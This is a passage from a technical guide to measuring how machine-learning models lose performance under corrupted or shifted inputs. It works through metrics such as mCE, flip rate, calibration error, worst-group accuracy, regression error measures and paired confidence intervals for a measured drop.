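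The finding soon ceased to hold. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared two networks of the same design. The one trained on ImageNet alone had an mCE of 66.6 and a relative mCE of 91.1. The other, trained first on about a billion Instagram photographs, had scores of 51.7 and 65.6. The largest network trained this way reached 45.7 and 61.8. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a later network called BEiTv2-L has an mCE of 28.6 and a relative mCE of 29.7. Its accuracy falls by 9.6 points, from 87.4 per cent on clean images to an average of 77.8 per cent on corrupted ones.

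The survey also lists a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 68.0, compared with 76.7 in the 2019 table. "ResNet-50" refers to an architecture rather than a specific trained model, and the version Wang and colleagues tested was about 4 points more accurate on clean images than the 2019 one. A report that compares a new model with "ResNet-50" should therefore identify the exact trained version.

Recent benchmarks keep the mCE formula but often replace AlexNet as the reference network. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies the formula to handwritten Tamil characters, with VGG16-BN as the reference at 1.00. ConvNeXt scored 0.75 and MnasNet 1.85, although MnasNet's clean accuracy was above 97 per cent. Both scores are relative to VGG16-BN's errors, so neither gives the network's own error rate. A score of 1.85 means an error rate of 7.4 per cent if VGG16-BN misreads 4 per cent of the characters under every corruption,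 but 74 per cent if it misreads 40 per cent.

*VLM-RobustBench* uses 49 types of alteration and takes the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference. Its two question sets have different reference models, with clean accuracies of 85.3 per cent on the easier set and 31.2 per cent on the harder one. A corruption error of 2, meaning twice the reference's error rate, is possible on the easier set. On the harder set it would require an error rate above 100 per cent, unless the alteration had improved the reference's accuracy. The mCE values from the two sets are therefore not comparable. The benchmark uses mCE to rank models, and uses the largest drop in accuracy and the frequency of severe failures to judge deployment risk.

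### Flip rate

To measure stability, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second data set, ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that gradually tilts, slides, brightens or changes in some other way. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames for which the network's top answer differs. For m sequences of n frames, it is the number of such changes divided by m(n − 1). The flip rate is this probability as a percentage of AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate averages it over ten types of change. For changes in object size, the flip probability was 15.6 per cent for ResNet-18 and 23.5 per cent for AlexNet, so ResNet-18's flip rate was 66 per cent.

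Noisy frames do not form a progression, so each one is instead compared with the clean first frame. This counts a lasting error repeatedly. Suppose a network classifies the first 16 frames of a 31-frame sequence correctly, then gives the same wrong answer for the last 15. That is one flip out of 30 comparisons in a tilt sequence, but 15 out of 30 in a noise sequence. Raw flip probabilities for tilt and noise are therefore not comparable.

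A network can have a better flip rate than another but handle corruption worse. VGG-19 had a better mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7). The flip rate covers only the top answer, whereas a photo search might show users the top five. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure reshuffling within that list as a top-5 distance. With batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, VGG-19's mean flip rate fell slightly to 65.1, but its mean top-5 distance rose from 78.6 to 80.5.

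### Precision, F1 and the area under the curve

For a network that detects something, such as a disease, accuracy is often less informative than separate rates for the two kinds of error. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of sick people the network identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. Precision is the share of people identified as sick who are actually sick. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

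Precision depends on how common the disease is. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in clean and changed data, and each set has 1,000 people.

| | Half have the disease | A tenth have it |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases detected | 450 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Precision falls from 0.90 to 0.50 even though the network treats sick and healthy people exactly as before. An evaluator who sees only the precision might blame a new scanner for what is really a different mix of patients. With π as the share of people who have the disease, precision is

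sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

Using the clean set's π in both calculations removes the effect of the class mix. The uncorrected figure is still worth reporting, because a doctor at the new hospital will find that half the alarms are false. *From Code to Field* could plot macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) against severity without any correction, because corrupting the same images doesn't change the mix.

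Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, so it does not change with the class mix as long as those recalls stay the same. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports it together with the probability that a label flips.

The area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every alarm threshold, also stays fixed when only the mix of sick and healthy people changes. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score from the network than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high even when the network fails at the threshold in use. Suppose three sick people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, three healthy people score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If a dim lamp halves every score,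 the order stays the same and the area is still 1, but no score reaches 0.5 and the network misses every case. An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on clean data, keep it fixed, and report sensitivity and specificity on the changed data along with the area.

### Calibration

Many systems pass uncertain cases to a person, which works only if the network's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

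Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions on clean inputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.032. If noise lowers the two accuracies to 0.75 and 0.45 but leaves the confidences unchanged, the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22.

Wang and colleagues divided each network's ECE on ImageNet-C by AlexNet's. Of the 24 networks they compared, 18 had a ratio above 1, meaning worse calibration than AlexNet, although all 24 had a better mCE. VOLO-D5 had one of the lowest mCEs, 42.9, but the highest calibration error, 2.28 times AlexNet's. The small network EdgeNeXt-S had a higher mCE, 61.2, but a ratio of only 0.67. These ratios compare the networks under corruption, but measuring how much calibration each network lost also requires its ECE on clean images.

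An inaccurate network can have a low ECE. One that is right 30 per cent of the time, always with 30 per cent confidence, has an ECE of zero. ECE also ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so underconfidence and overconfidence raise it equally. Overconfidence is usually worse in a medical system, and a plot of accuracy against confidence shows which of the two has occurred.

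### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can stay high while a network fails a small group of people. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups that the evaluator defines beforehand, such as hospitals, regions or age bands. Suppose a clinic's patients are 90 per cent adults and 10 per cent children, and a new camera lowers accuracy from 94 to 93 per cent for adults and from 80 to 60 per cent for children. Overall accuracy falls by 2.9 points, from 92.6 to 89.7 per cent, while worst-group accuracy falls by 20 points.

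WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tests networks on shifts from real applications, including changes of time, place and image quality. In one task, networks identify land use from satellite images, and each network's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

Worst-group accuracy is also useful when the mix of cases might change, because overall accuracy cannot fall below it as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. The speech system that is 94 per cent accurate for men and 86 per cent accurate for women will score at least 86 per cent with any proportion of men and women.

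The group with the lowest accuracy on clean data may not be the one that loses the most accuracy when the inputs change. If accuracy had fallen from 94 to 79 per cent for adults and from 80 to 78 per cent for children, worst-group accuracy would have dropped by only 2 points, despite the 15-point loss for adults. The report should therefore give the accuracy for every group. Small groups give noisy scores, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be below the true worst-group accuracy, so group size matters when planning the test set.

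### Posterior agreement

Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of robustness. They say a robustness measure should never rise as the shift gets stronger, and should distinguish models only by their response to the shift. Accuracy fails the second condition, in their view, because a perfect classifier and one that gives the same answer to every input are both unaffected by any shift, but their accuracies differ greatly.

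Their replacement, posterior agreement, needs no labels. It compares the network's class probabilities for each clean input with those for its changed version:

1. Multiply the network's raw scores by a number β and convert them to probabilities. At β = 0 all classes are equally likely, and at a high β almost all the probability goes to the top class.
2. For each input, multiply the clean and changed probabilities class by class and add up the products. The result is the overlap.
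3. Average the logarithms of the overlaps and add ln K, where K is the number of classes.
4. Repeat with other values of β, the same for all inputs, and keep the highest result.

Posterior agreement lies between 0 and ln K. Suppose there are two classes and the network's two raw scores always differ by the same amount. If the network changes its answer on a share m of the inputs, with m below one half, the best β gives ln 2 + m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m). This is 0.69 when no answer changes and 0.37 when 10 per cent do, and it approaches 0 as m approaches one half. When confidence is equal everywhere, as here, posterior agreement is the share of changed answers on another scale. It adds information when confidence varies, because a changed answer lowers it more if the network was sure of both answers.

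The objection about the constant classifier applies to accuracy on the changed set but not to the drop in accuracy. If each clean input has an altered version with the same label, the constant classifier has the same accuracy on both sets, so its drop is zero, as is the perfect classifier's. The drop doesn't detect the instability of a classifier that guesses at random, because its answers keep changing while its accuracy stays about the same. Counting flips is enough to detect this, without any optimisation over β.

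The experiments are less decisive than the argument. Carvalho and colleagues attacked image classifiers with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's error. They compared posterior agreement with the attack failure rate, a measure based on accuracy. The undefended network had a high failure rate but low agreement, because it gave its wrong answers as much confidence as its right ones. They take this to mean that the failure rate overestimates the network's robustness, but the attack may have been weak. Orhan's version, with only ten steps, reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0 per cent. When Carvalho and colleagues ran stronger attacks on ImageNet classifiers, both measures ranked the defences the same way, though the failure rate did so only after the share of attacked images reached about 80 per cent.

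Posterior agreement also does not always meet the conditions that Carvalho and colleagues set. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, agreement stayed level or rose slightly as they changed more features, while accuracy fell. When they compared a data set with itself, every network should have received the top score, but the search for β stopped early and the scores depended on each network's confidence on clean data.

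A more basic problem arose in a test on film reviews, where adding adjectives that reinforced a review's sentiment made the network more confident and more accurate but lowered posterior agreement. Carvalho and colleagues consider this drop correct because the network responded to the change. By the ISO/IEC notion of sensitivity, however, the network was right to respond.

Posterior agreement did help with choosing when to stop training. Carvalho and colleagues trained networks on digits whose colour partly predicted the label, and chose the stopping point by either validation accuracy or posterior agreement. Choosing by agreement usually gave better accuracy on shifted test images, by as much as 16.6 percentage points, though in a few cases accuracy was up to 2.8 points worse. They judged the benefit by accuracy and write that both kinds of measure are valuable. Posterior agreement is best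 understood as a stability measure that takes confidence into account. It requires a changed version of every clean input, so it cannot compare Austrian recordings with unrelated German ones. It also gives its highest score to a network whose output does not depend on its input.

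## Measuring the loss in regression

A network that predicts a quantity is almost never exactly right, so evaluators measure the size of its errors instead of counting correct answers. The drop in performance is the increase in error from the clean set to the changed one. If a forecast of electricity demand is off by an average of 2 gigawatts in ordinary weather and 3 in a heatwave, the drop is 1 gigawatt, or half the clean error.

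The standards give little guidance on which error measure to use. ISO/IEC's TR 24029-1, which uses the term "interpolation" for regression, lists root mean square error, maximum error and the correlation between actual and predicted values. The draft of Part 3 refers readers to another document for regression metrics, but the published edition of that document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), covers only classification and is due for revision.

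### What each metric responds to

The error on one test example is the predicted value minus the actual one. Five metrics summarise the errors on a whole test set:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors.
- Maximum error is the size of the largest single error.
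- Correlation here compares the actual values with the predicted ones.
- R-squared is 1 − MSE/variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the actual values from their own mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts that mean.

MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the target, but RMSE gives large errors more weight. If ten forecasts are each off by 2, both metrics are 2. If nine are perfect and one is off by 20, MAE is still 2 but RMSE is 6.3. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared the two on house prices and household electricity use, and found that sharp power spikes greatly inflated RMSE in one part of the data. It recommends MAE if such extremes are anomalies that shouldn't dominate the result. But predicting the spikes may be a grid operator's main reason for forecasting, which would favor RMSE.

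The table gives invented results for a network whose errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to its predictions. In the clean set, the actual values have a variance of 100.

| Test set | MAE | RMSE | Correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Every prediction is 8 higher | 8.2 | 9.4 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| One prediction in 100 moves by 50, up or down | 4.4 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
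| Same errors, target variance of 30 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Errors twice as large, target variance of 400 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The rare large errors barely change MAE but raise RMSE by 41 per cent. Reporting both makes such failures visible, because RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE when errors are normally distributed. In this example the ratio rises to 1.6, so a few inputs account for much of the loss. The constant shift does not change the correlation, and neither do the doubled errors when the spread of the targets also doubles.

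Maximum error is the obvious metric when a single bad prediction could do harm, but it tends to rise with the number of examples tested. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, on average one in 100 is larger than 2.6 standard deviations and one in 10,000 is larger than 3.9. With an RMSE of 5, those thresholds are about 13 and 19. A team with 10,000 clean examples and 100 changed ones could therefore find a lower maximum error on the changed set even though the network is equally accurate on both. Comparing equal numbers of examples avoids this, and so does replacing the maximum with a fixed percentile, such as the error that 1 per cent of predictions exceed. A percentile is also less sensitive to a single wrong label.

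### R-squared and the range of the targets

In the table, R-squared falls from 0.75 (1 − 25/100) to 0.17 (1 − 25/30) because the variance of the targets falls, even though the MSE stays at 25. This could happen to a network that predicts house prices if the clean set covers a whole country and the changed set covers one suburb of similar houses. R-squared can also stay the same when the errors grow, which is more dangerous. If RMSE doubles to 10 and the variance rises to 400, R-squared is 1 − 100/400, which is still 0.75.

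Corrupting an input normally leaves its target unchanged, so a clean set and its corrupted copy have the same target variance. R-squared can then change only if the MSE does. With natural shifts, the evaluator collects new examples with new targets, whose variance may differ, so R-squared can change even when the MSE stays the same.

*The out-of-sample R^2* (2023) explains that people use R-squared anyway because the MSE is hard to interpret, as it depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the data vary. The paper defines R-squared as a comparison with a baseline model, which helps in interpreting the suburb's score of 0.17: the network does little better there than quoting the average price. But R-squared is the wrong measure for deciding whether the network's predictions have got worse.

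*Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (2024) adapts networks to new inputs and scores them by R-squared with the usual denominator, the variance of the test targets. Scores for several methods on one test set can be compared safely because they all have the same denominator. But subtracting R-squared on changed inputs from R-squared on clean inputs is safe only if the targets have the same variance in both test sets.

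A simple remedy is to divide by the same variance every time. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) does this for networks that infer properties of a scene from an image, using the variance over the full data set instead of over the test set. Dividing by the clean variance of 100 throughout keeps the suburb's score at 0.75 and lowers the score for the doubled errors to 1 − 100/100 = 0. R-squared is then the MSE on another scale, so it is a fair measure of loss.

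If errors grow with the target, as with the electricity forecast that is always off by 5 per cent, a percentage error is a better measure than an error with a fixed denominator. Percentage errors become unstable when actual values are close to zero, so they don't suit temperatures in Celsius, for example.

### Negative scores and floors

R-squared has no lower limit, and it is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the mean. *A First Step Towards Distribution Invariant Regression Metrics* (2020) notes that nonlinear models can do this, but treats predicting the mean as the worst case for linear regression. That is true only for the data used to fit the line. On changed inputs, a linear model can also do much worse than the mean.

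In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions, on one task after another. They then tested it on versions of those tasks with changes such as different lighting or camera angles. To find out what information the model's internal signals contained, they fitted linear regressions that predicted an object's position from those signals in ordinary scenes, then applied the regressions to altered scenes.

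Many of the resulting R-squared values were far below zero, so Ruiz and colleagues plotted every value below −1 as −1. They said so in the caption and an appendix, and marked the affected points with open symbols. Without this disclosure, readers would underestimate the largest errors. The median score for object position was about −1.32 with signals from the part that combines vision and language, and −3.33 with signals from the part that generates movements. These medians correspond to an MSE of 2.3 and 4.3 times the target variance, but a point at either value is plotted at −1, which corresponds to 2 times.

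Floors also distort averages. If three test sets give R-squared values of 0.5, −1.5 and −4, their average is −1.67. With a floor of −1 the average becomes −0.5, and with a floor of 0 it becomes +0.17, so a network that failed badly on two of three sets appears slightly better than guessing the mean. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* sets negative values to 0 in its plots but lists the original values in an appendix. An evaluator who uses a floor should state it, count the affected values and calculate every average before applying it.

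Useful information may remain even when R-squared is very negative. When Ruiz and colleagues fitted new regressions on the altered scenes, the scores recovered at least partly in most cases. They concluded that much of the information was probably still there but that the old regressions no longer decoded it correctly.

### Bias, spread and calibration

Two networks with the same RMSE may need very different repairs. In the table, adding 8 to every prediction raised RMSE from 5 to 9.4. The mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

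MSE = bias² + spread²,

where bias is the average error and spread is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Here the MSE is 8² + 5² = 89, and the square root of 89 is 9.4. Subtracting 8 from every prediction brings RMSE back to 5. If the bias were 0 and the spread 9.4, RMSE would be the same, but subtracting a constant could not reduce it. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists this mixing of systematic and random error among RMSE's weaknesses.

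Medical statisticians have a finer version of this split. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe external validation, which tests a model on patients other than those used to develop it. For outcomes such as blood pressure, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends examining at least four quantities:

- R-squared.
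- Calibration-in-the-large, which is the difference between the average predicted and average actual values, and so the same thing as bias.
- The calibration slope.
- The variance of the differences between predicted and actual values.

The number of patients needed can differ greatly between performance measures. *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* calculated 769 for R-squared and 31 for calibration-in-the-large.

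To find the calibration slope, the evaluator fits the line actual = a + b × predicted to the test set. The slope b should be 1 and the intercept a should be 0. *Development and external validation of a clinical prediction model* uses the slope to check whether its predictions of how well patients recover after surgery are too extreme or too conservative. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For instance, if patients at a new clinic average a blood pressure of 120 when a network predicts 100, and 160 when it predicts 180, the line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 70.

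The intercept is the height of the line at a predicted blood pressure of zero, so an intercept of 70 does not mean that predictions are off by 70 on average. If the slope is 0.5 and the average prediction is 140, the average actual value is 70 + 0.5 × 140 = 140, and the bias is zero. The intercept equals the average correction needed only when the slope is 1, so calibration-in-the-large is worth reporting separately.

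With the slope, the squared error splits into three parts:

MSE = bias² + (1 − b)² × variance of the predictions + variance around the fitted line.

Suppose that on a changed set the bias is 8, the slope is 0.5, the predictions have a variance of 100 and the variance around the line is 25. The MSE is then 64 + 25 + 25 = 114, and the RMSE is 10.7. Correcting the bias reduces the RMSE to 7.1, and correcting the slope as well reduces it to 5. No straight-line correction can remove the remaining error. Estimating the corrections requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and the evaluator should check the corrected network on other examples from the same conditions.

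The calibration slope has to come from regressing actual values on predicted values, because the reverse regression can hide the effect of noise. Suppose a network's predictions equal the actual values plus unrelated noise with a variance of 25, and the actual values have a variance of 100. Regressing predicted on actual values gives a slope of 1. Regressing actual on predicted values gives 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, which correctly shows that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. But with errors of this kind, the calibration slope also depends on how much the actual values vary. If their variance falls to 30 and the noise stays the same, the slope falls to 30/(30 + 25), or about 0.55.

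### Error and uncertainty together

Some networks give an uncertainty with each prediction, so that a person can take over the doubtful cases. A larger error under changed inputs then does less harm if the network's uncertainty is highest where its errors are largest. *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark of real changes in data across several large tasks, measures error and uncertainty together with an error-retention curve:

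1. Sort the predictions by the network's uncertainty.
2. Replace the most uncertain prediction with the true value, so that its error becomes zero, and recalculate the mean error over the whole set.
3. Repeat with the next most uncertain prediction until none are left.
4. Plot the mean error against the share of predictions retained.

The area under this curve, R-AUC, is lower for a better network. Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 1, 4, 9 and 36. With all four retained, the MSE is 50/4 = 12.5. If the order of the uncertainties matches the order of the errors, replacing the predictions with their true values one at a time, most uncertain first, lowers the MSE to 3.5, 1.25, 0.25 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 2.8. The area is 9.7 if the order of the uncertainties is reversed, and 6.25 on average if it is random.

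*Shifts 2.0* (2022) points out that a network can achieve a lower area either through better predictions or through uncertainties that follow the errors more closely. The area alone is therefore ambiguous. A network with an MSE of 5.6 and randomly ordered uncertainties would also have an average area of 2.8, although its MSE is less than half the first network's. The first network is preferable if experts can check many cases, and the second if every prediction goes straight into use. Reporting the error at full retention next to R-AUC, for both the clean and changed sets, shows whether the predictions or the uncertainties got worse.

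The curve has a further weakness in regression. Once the true values have replaced most of the systematic errors, random noise in the targets dominates the remaining error, so the left end of the curve reveals little about the network. *Shifts* therefore also introduces the "acceptable prediction", one whose error is small enough for the purpose, such as a temperature forecast within 2 degrees of the true value. Each prediction is then either acceptable or not, much as a classification is either right or wrong.

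A retention curve depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it doesn't change if the network doubles or halves all of them. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) checks their size by dividing RMSE by the square root of the network's average predicted error variance. This ratio should be close to 1 at every level of retention. If a network always predicts a standard deviation of 5 and its RMSE rises from 5 to 10 on changed inputs, the ratio rises from 1 to 2, which means the network is now overconfident by a factor of two. In the paper's experiments, the ratio was much closer to 1 for an ensemble of several networks than for a single network.

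### Theta-robustness

When the change is random noise, each run of the test gives a slightly different error. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs, with a standard deviation of σ times that of each input. A network's theta-robustness is the smallest number θ for which

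P(MSE with noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

They use α = 0.05, so the MSE stays at or below θ in at least 95 per cent of noise draws. A lower θ means a more robust network. One can estimate θ by adding fresh noise to the test set 1,000 times, calculating the MSE each time and taking the 950th smallest value. This requires only the network's outputs and the true values, so it works for any kind of model.

Levene and Harris tested the measure on two regression and three classification data sets. For classification, they replaced the MSE with a similar squared error of class probabilities. One regression network predicts the cancer death rate in the United States from the calendar year, and the other predicts flu vaccination rates from an index number. They increased σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and divided θ by the error without noise. This ratio reached 2 at a σ of 0.055 for cancer deaths and 0.073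 for flu vaccination.

Levene and Harris call the two regression sets a proof of concept. Each set has only 31 examples, and they tested the networks on the same examples they trained them on. Testing on training data usually makes the noise-free error too small, and dividing by that error makes θ look worse. The noise is also hard to interpret. The years run from 1990 to 2020, so a σ of 0.055 is about half a year, but people don't normally read a calendar year with a random error of that size.

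Their overall robustness index has a more serious problem. They fit an S-shaped curve to the growth of θ for each data set and rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1. The index is the average share of the noise range over which a data set's curve lies below the others, and a higher value is meant to indicate greater robustness.

| Data set | σ at which θ is twice the noise-free error | Robustness index |
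|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |

The index ranks deaths from cancer as the most robust, although its error bound doubles soonest. The rescaling causes this. The fitted curve for deaths from cancer levels off at 242 times the noise-free error, so a doubling hardly shows on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve for heart disease levels off at about 2.2 times. The index therefore compares how early the curves rise relative to their own ceilings, and ignores how much damage the noise does. θ itself, or its ratio to the noise-free error, is the safer number to report. (The paper's formula for R-squared also lacks the "1 −", so a perfect fit would score 0, yet it reports 0.9993 as a very good fit.)

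Like maximum error, θ depends on the size of the test set. Suppose a network is perfect on clean inputs and the noise gives each prediction an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 5. The expected MSE is 25 for any number of examples. With 31 examples, the MSE varies considerably between draws of the noise, and θ is about 36. With 10,000 examples, the variation mostly averages out, and θ is about 25.6. Values of θ are therefore comparable only if they come from test sets of the same size, and preferably from the same test set.

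The 95 per cent figure accounts for the randomness of the noise but not for the choice of test examples, so a θ computed from 31 examples may not hold for the next 31. θ also bounds only the average error, so a few predictions can be far off while the MSE stays below θ. A bound for Gaussian noise does not apply to other faults, such as a broken sensor that always reads zero.

Levene and Harris also define a stability measure, the mean squared difference between the network's outputs with and without noise, which doesn't require true values. RMSE can change by at most the square root of this measure. If that root is 2 and the clean RMSE is 5, the RMSE with the same noise must lie between 3 and 7. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy cannot drop by more than the share of its answers that changed. If the change to the inputs doesn't alter the true values, a team can use the RMSE limit to rule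 out a large loss before paying for new measurements.

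## Putting an error range on a measured drop

Like a single score, a measured drop has a sampling error. Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 1,000 clean images and on a noisy version of each. The classifier gets 900 clean images and 860 noisy ones right, so the drop is 4.0 percentage points. Since every noisy image has a clean partner, the evaluator can also count what happened to each pair:

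| | Right when noisy | Wrong when noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 80 |

The noise made 60 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct. These 80 images are the discordant pairs, in which the classifier is right on one version and wrong on the other. Only they contribute to the drop, which is (60 − 20)/1,000.

### Paired and unpaired intervals

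To find the standard error, give each image a value of +1 if the noise broke the answer, −1 if it repaired the answer and 0 otherwise. The drop is the average of these values, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. With b broken and c repaired answers among n pairs, this is

SE(paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error here is √(80 − 1.6)/1,000 = 0.0089, or 0.89 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured drop of 4.0 points, from 2.3 to 5.7 points.

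Someone who treated the clean and noisy images as two separate samples would use a different formula, with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and sample sizes n₁ and n₂:

SE(unpaired) = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

This gives a standard error of 1.45 points and an interval from 1.2 to 6.8. The formula would be right if the network were no more likely to classify a noisy image correctly when it had classified the clean version correctly. There would then be about 126 broken and 86 repaired answers. The actual numbers are much lower because an image that is easy when clean usually stays easy when noisy. An evaluator using unrelated clean and noisy images would need about 2,700 of each to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

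The two accuracies don't determine the paired interval. If the noise had broken 140 answers and repaired 100, the classifier would still have scored 900 and 860, but the interval would run from 1.0 to 7.0. A report should therefore give the numbers of broken and repaired answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two sets of results:

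SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

In the example, the separate standard errors are 0.95 and 1.10 points and r is 0.63, so the formula again gives 0.89 points. Miller uses the formula to compare two models on the same questions, but it works equally well for one model on two versions of each image.

Most natural shifts have no paired inputs, so the unpaired formula is correct. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 90 per cent of 1,000 German recordings right and 86 per cent of 250 Austrian ones. The drop is again 4.0 points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 8.7. The Austrian recordings account for 84 per cent of the variance, so collecting more German ones would narrow the interval only slightly.

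### McNemar's test

If noise were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. With 80 tosses, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √80, or 8.9. The observed difference of 40 is about 4.5 times as large. McNemar's test uses the square of this ratio:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 40²/80 = 20.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. For a χ² of 3.84 it is 5 per cent, the usual limit for calling a result statistically significant. For a χ² of 20 it is about 8 in a million. With only a few discordant pairs, the χ² approximation is unreliable, and the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

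A small p-value doesn't mean the drop is large. If 60 broken and 20 repaired answers came from 100,000 images instead of 1,000, χ² would still be 20, but the drop would be only 0.04 points. The interval is more useful because it also gives the size of the drop.

McNemar's test and the interval rarely lead to different conclusions when both are computed from the same pairs. Dividing the drop by its paired standard error and squaring the result gives 20.4, close to McNemar's statistic of 20. The difference comes from the term (b − c)²/n, which McNemar's formula omits. If zero is well inside the interval but McNemar's test gives a very small p-value, the two calculations were probably run on different data.

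### The paired bootstrap

F1, RMSE and mCE have no comparably simple formula for the standard error of a drop. F1 is a ratio of counts, RMSE is the square root of an average, and mCE averages 15 ratios. The bootstrap works for all of them by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Put all the results for one image, clean and changed, in one row of a table.
2. Draw 1,000 rows at random, returning each row before drawing the next. Some rows will appear several times, and about 37 per cent won't appear at all.
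3. Calculate the clean score, the changed score and the drop from these rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 drops.
5. Sort the drops and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining range is the 95 per cent interval.

In the worked example, the bootstrap would give almost the same interval as the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and recommends it only for complicated metrics or sampling schemes. Drawing clean and noisy images separately is an easy mistake, and would widen the interval to roughly 1.2 to 6.8 because it breaks up the pairs.

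For F1, the evaluator counts detections and false alarms again in every resample. For RMSE, each row holds the errors on the clean and changed inputs, and in step 3 the evaluator squares each set of errors, averages the squares and takes the square root. For mCE, each row holds an image's results under all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so each resample gives 15 corruption errors and their average. AlexNet's error rates can stay fixed at their published values, since they only set the scale.

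The bootstrap cannot make up for events that are missing from the sample. In the previous section's example, nine of the ten forecasts were perfect and one was off by 20, giving an RMSE of 6.3. About 35 per cent of resamples leave out the bad forecast and have an RMSE of zero. The interval runs from 0 to about 11, but no resample contains an error of 50, even if such errors occur in use. The bootstrap is also unsuitable for the maximum error, because no resample can contain a larger error than the original sample. If a network makes no mistakes in the test, every resample gives the same score and the interval has no width. Rare failures therefore need the exact intervals described in a later section.

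### Many versions of one image

Testing 1,000 images in 75 corrupted versions each gives 75,000 results, but these are not 75,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a bird is half hidden behind a branch, the network may miss it in all 75 versions. The within-image correlation ρ measures how similar the results for two versions of the same image tend to be. With m versions per image, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

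design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 75 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 74 × 0.5 = 38. The 75,000 results therefore carry as much information as about 2,000 independent ones (75,000/38). If the average accuracy is 60 per cent, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.18 points, but the correct value is √38 times as large, about 1.1 points.

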